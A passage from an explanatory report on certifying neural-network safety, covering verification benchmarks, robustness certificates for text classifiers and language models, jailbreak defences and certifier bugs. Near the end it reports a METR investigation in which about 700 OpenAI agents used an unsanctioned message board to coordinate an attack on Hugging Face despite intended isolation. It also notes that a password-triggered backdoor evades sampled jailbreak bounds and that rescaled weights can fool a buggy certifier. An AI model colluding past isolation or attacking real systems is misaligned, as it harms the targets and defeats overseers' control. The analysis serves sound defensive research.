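According to both theorems, no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, so the first alone would establish the trilemma if P ≠ NP. The theorem about evidence matters because Agarwal claims it would hold even if P = NP.

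Its proof assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by running it on chosen inputs. Agarwal's own definition is broader because it gives the verifier the system itself, and real verifiers read the weights. Interval propagation certifies infinitely many inputs with one calculation. Similarly, one can prove that ReLU(x) is never negative without trying any value of x.

In the paper's main example, a system outputs 1 when its input x, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal points out that systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs except on inputs between those numbers, so tests elsewhere cannot distinguish them. But a verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05. Even a verifier that has access only to outputs could distinguish the two systems by testing x = 0.05, where the first outputs 1 and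 the second outputs 0.

The claim about P = NP is wrong for the same reason. If P equaled NP, a fast verifier could read a ReLU network's weights and decide exactly whether one score exceeds another for every input in a box, even though the box contains infinitely many.

Agarwal also reports a small experiment in which a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs learned to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal then used interval propagation to try to prove this for ten boxes of increasing size within that square of inputs. The proof succeeded for boxes covering up to 49% of the square and failed for larger ones. For the whole square, interval propagation could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002.

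There are simpler explanations for this failure than Agarwal's, which treats it as the gap that the theorem about evidence predicts. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the property may be false in part of the square, in which case no sound verifier could certify the whole square. Interval propagation is also imprecise, so the 49% result is specific to this method as well as this network. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions. The network is linear in each region, so a complete verifier could check the property almost immediately.

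Part of the argument still holds, because outside auditors often have access only to a model's outputs, and for large networks no finite number of tests can then rule out bad behaviour on some other input. The NP-completeness result is also correct, but it concerns the hardest networks. Developers need only one system that is both useful and possible to verify, not a verifier that recognises every aligned system, and they can train that system to be verifiable, as Shi and Li did with their controllers.

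The trilemma also takes a mathematical definition of alignment as given, although producing one is probably the hardest step. Even a perfect verifier could not check for alignment without that definition. If someone had it, an incomplete verifier that certified even one capable system would be extremely valuable.

### What has to come from outside the proofs

The aircraft proofs extended as far as they did because engineers could supply a specification, a bounded domain and a model of the environment. The specification ruled out near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at about the same altitude. The domain consisted of a few numbers, such as distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The model described how far an aircraft turns in a second and what the intruder might do.

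Not every guarantee needs all three. A globally robust network needs no model of the world, but it guarantees only that inputs with different answers are far apart. Statistical testing needs no equations, but someone has to judge each result and make sure the tests resemble real use. Proofs about what happens over time need all three, and the verifier cannot check whether any of them is right.

Even a correct specification may cover only part of the intended objective. People want an aircraft to avoid collisions and also to reach its destination without constant detours. When Julian and Kochenderfer retrained their networks to alert more often, safety became easier to prove, but pilots would get more warnings. A specification that covers only collisions provides no basis for preferring the network that alerts less often.

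## Whether certificates carry over to deployed systems, language models and agents

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each and take five numbers as input. The AI systems that people worry about most have billions of weights, process long texts and act by writing more text. Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017, but mostly on image classifiers and small controllers.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

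The main track of the 2026 verification competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of them within the time limits, either by proving the specification or by finding a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues give its results on each benchmark, including these (parameters are the weights and other numbers that training sets):

| Task | Parameters per network | Numbers per input | Proved | Disproved | Problems |
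|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Sorting small images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Classifying small images with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
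| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its problems. Some allowed changes to only one pixel, and others allowed changes to the whole photograph. The difficulty of a proof depends less on the number of parameters than on how many ReLUs a permitted change could switch on or off, and a small enough change switches very few.

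The transformers were harder to certify, although they have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed this benchmark, deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and the models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The radius was 1/255, one step in brightness. The team had already removed most images that an attack could flip and those that a basic method could certify, so 123 out of 200 is a score on difficult cases and a poor guide to overall certified accuracy. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the benchmark contains almost no false statements, so it may not expose a tool that reports proofs it does not have, and the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

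Eleven of the 24 benchmarks check local robustness. Eight of these allow small changes to pixels, and the other three allow small camera movements, slanted handwriting or reworded sentences. These eleven contain two thirds of the problems. Two more benchmarks mix robustness with other properties. Another is on malware, and the organisers have not yet published a description of it. The remaining ten check, for example, that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, that predicted power flows do not exceed an electricity grid's limits, or that a database network's errors stay within bounds. Two of these ten exist only to test the verifiers. None of the benchmarks with a description includes a network that writes text.

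AI is speeding up this work. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second and received no penalties for wrong answers.

### Image classifiers with billions of parameters

Networks designed for certification can be much larger than VGG-16. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained classifiers with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They trained separate networks for a small and a large ℓ2 radius:

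| | 1 billion parameters | 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Small radius (36/255): ordinary accuracy | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Small radius (36/255): certified robust accuracy | 40.3% | 41.2% |
| Large radius (1): ordinary accuracy | 40.2% | 41.0% |
| Large radius (1): certified robust accuracy | 21.1% | 22.4% |

The best earlier network of this kind reached 14.2% at the large radius. Hu and colleagues built theirs from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most 1. Some layers rotate the data, which preserves distances, and others shift numbers between neighbouring parts of the image.

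Size alone therefore doesn't prevent certification. But training for the larger radius lowers ordinary accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

### Why language models are harder

The transformers behind most language models rely on an operation called attention. For each word, an attention layer gives every word in the text a weight and outputs a weighted average. According to Brau and colleagues, attention is the only standard layer without a Lipschitz constant.

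A small example shows why attention has none. Suppose a text has two words, which the model represents by the numbers x and y, and the layer's output for the first word is

(exp(x²) × x + exp(xy) × y) / (exp(x²) + exp(xy)).

When x is 0, the two weights are equal and the output is y/2. If y is 10, raising x to 0.01 moves the output from 5 to about 5.25, which is 25 times as far as x moved. If y is 100, the same change moves the output from 50 to about 73, more than 2,000 times as far. The slope at x = 0 is 1/2 + y²/4, which grows without limit as y increases, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs.

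The internal values of real models stay within a limited range, and a verifier can still bound attention over a small box, as several did for the vision transformers. But designers can no longer use the low-compute method, which needs only one constant for the whole network. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing attention with their shifts.

Text also lacks an obvious norm, because two texts of different lengths have no straight-line distance. Researchers often use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain why interval propagation handles this distance badly. It requires a fixed number of inputs, so it cannot handle insertions or deletions. If an attacker may replace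 any one character, the range at every position has to include every possible character. The resulting box therefore contains every text of that length, including those with more than one character changed.

A small edit can also change a text's meaning greatly. "Payment is now due" and "Payment is not due" differ by one character, while a faithful paraphrase may differ by dozens. If a classifier correctly decides from the first sentence that a bill needs paying, a certificate covering every one-character edit to that sentence would prove that it gets the second one wrong.

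Language model outputs are also harder to certify. A robustness certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, chooses from 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. Requiring exactly the same text would be too strict, since "Yes" and "Yes, it is" are equally good answers to many questions. Someone therefore has to decide which answers count as equivalent or acceptable, and in practice people often use another network to judge this.

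### Certificates for classifying text

The clearest guarantees for text are for small classifiers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues derived a Lipschitz constant G, with respect to Levenshtein distance, for convolutional networks, which apply the same calculation to each short stretch of characters. The certified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by G, rounded down. A gap of 2.6 with G = 1 guarantees that up to two character edits won't change the answer. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the training keeps G at or below 1 by dividing each layer's output by that layer's constant.

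On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the classifier was correct and certified against any single edit for 38.80% of articles, and against any two edits for 13.93%. The certificate guarantees that the predicted topic stays the same for every text within that many edits of the article.

The competition's sentence benchmark is closer to AI safety. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated reworded versions of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right class. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any actual sentence. The proofs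 cover the classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers, so a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

Other certificates cover filters that screen prompts before a language model answers them. A method from 2023 called erase-and-check can guard against an attacker who disguises a harmful request by appending up to 20 tokens. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, the method is guaranteed to flag it with up to 20 tokens appended. The guarantee does not cover harmful requests that the filter fails to flag on their own, and 21 checks give the filter 21 chances to block a harmless prompt by mistake.

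A newer approach applies randomized smoothing to prompts. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), the classifier keeps k of a prompt's N parts at random, classifies what is left, and repeats this to take a vote. If an attacker changes r parts, the chance that a random selection avoids all of them is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 20 parts, of which the classifier keeps 4, and one changed part, ρ is 0.8. The attacker can then influence at most 20% of the votes. In the worst case the leading class loses 20 percentage points and the runner-up gains 20, so the verdict is certain to survive if the lead is more than 40 points. It then stays fixed for every prompt that differs in one part.

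The paper's theorem, however, requires only a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ. In this example that is −0.6, which any majority satisfies. A vote of 51% to 49% would count as certified, although changing one part could turn it into 31% to 69%. The two bounds in the paper's proof give the correct condition, a lead of more than 2 − 2ρ.

### Certificates for what a language model writes

Certificates for a language model's answers are mostly statistical. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes characters in each, and combines the model's responses. Its original certificate assumed that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested two kinds of attack and found that their success rates fell gradually as more characters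 changed. The paper therefore assumes only that each altered copy fails with probability at least 1 − ε.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the defence takes a majority vote over five copies. The attack then has to work on at least three of them, which happens about 6% of the time if the copies are independent. This certificate limits the chance of a successful jailbreak for any attack that satisfies the assumption. But the evidence for the assumption comes from known attacks, and someone could design a new attack that survives typing errors, for instance by repeating the request several times.

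*Lumos* (2025) makes no such assumption about how attacks fail. It samples 50 jailbreaks for each of ten prompts and calculates bounds on the probability of a safe answer. For Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), the bounds are 60% to 100% on one prompt and 0% to 56% on another. Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) does somewhat better on average, but even its best lower bound is only 79%, so it could still answer about one jailbreak in five unsafely.

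These bounds apply to jailbreaks drawn from the same source as the sample. A model that has learned to behave well unless a message contains a certain password could get the same bounds as a model that always behaves well, because a random sample of jailbreaks would almost never include the password.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to giving a language model an ordinary robustness certificate. It studies the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and tests whether the model's next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. Changes that small are unlikely to turn the prompt into different text, because replacing a word usually changes those numbers much more. The method also relies on a safety factor that is supported by experiments but not proven.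 Raising the factor to 2 removed the false certificates found in tests and lowered the share of certified samples from 54% to 40%.

An answer usually has many tokens. If each token independently had a 40% chance of having a certificate, only about 6% of three-token answers would have certificates for all three tokens.

### Errors between the proof and the program

A certificate is useful only if the program that issues it is correct and the network runs as the proof assumes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports serious faults in the program that Leino and colleagues published for their globally robust networks.

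Tobler and colleagues began with an MNIST network that was not trained for robustness and classified 98.45% of test images correctly. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. Since 2 × ReLU(z/2) = ReLU(z), the network's outputs stayed the same. But the small weights triggered a bug that made Leino and colleagues' program calculate Lipschitz constants far below the true ones. The program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, where Leino and colleagues' own robust network had reached 63%. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified test images, nearly nine in ten. Someone could publish such a network online and mislead anyone who checked it with that program.

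They also found that the program certified an input at any radius if all its scores were equal. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check code against a formal specification. The replacement calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

But the network itself still rounds its calculations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this rounding could make the verified program's certificates false. For three normally trained networks, a search for counterexamples found them only at radii of about two millionths or less. It found none for any certified test image at the radii people use.

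Murray then altered the networks to make rounding matter. The MNIST version adds a million to every number in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the next. With exact arithmetic, the two steps cancel almost perfectly. But near a million, float32, the number format these networks use, can store only multiples of 0.0625, so it rounds 1,000,000.03 to 1,000,000 and loses the 0.03.

The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. Murray's search found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates. In similar networks, the search disproved 2.5% of the certificates for clothing images and 7.9% of those for small photographs. Murray's new certifier accounts for rounding and rejected every certificate that the search had disproved.

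General verifiers make mistakes too. The competition's organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. If a tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers accept the proof without checking it. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

Better engineering can fix most of these problems.

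### A case of agent misconduct

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes serious misconduct by OpenAI's agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation, the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), about 700 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they worked together on goals that they could not have achieved alone.

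A certificate measured in character edits could have guaranteed that an agent's next action would stay the same if one or two characters of its input changed. A message from another agent can add hundreds of characters, far more than such a certificate covers. And if an agent was already going to join the attack, the certificate would have guaranteed only that changing one or two characters would not stop it.

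A certified filter might have helped if it had been applied to the agents' messages and had classified the plan as harmful. The certificate would then have ensured that slight rewording could not get the plan past the filter. But planning attacks is part of the task in a cybersecurity evaluation. The filter would have had to distinguish a permitted target from a real company, which may be impossible from the wording of a message alone.

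Statistical certificates are weak here because there were so many agents. Suppose testers had run 3,000 trials with single agents and seen no misconduct. They could conclude with 95% confidence that an agent starts such an attack in fewer than about 0.1% of runs. If the true rate were 0.1% and the agents acted independently, the chance that at least one of 700 would start an attack is

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%.

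Trials with isolated agents would also reveal little about what agents do once hundreds of them can exchange messages.

The most relevant guarantee would have concerned the software around the agents. Engineers could try to prove that no agent can pass information to another or reach an outside computer, whatever text it produces. Such a proof would not depend on the agents' goals. The approach resembles the verified firewall that ARIA has considered. The proof would have to cover every channel between the agents, including shared files and any tools they use. If the engineers overlooked one, the agents could communicate through it even though the proof was valid for the system the engineers had described.

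Effective isolation would have prevented the coordination, but METR's investigators had to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning to understand why so many took part.
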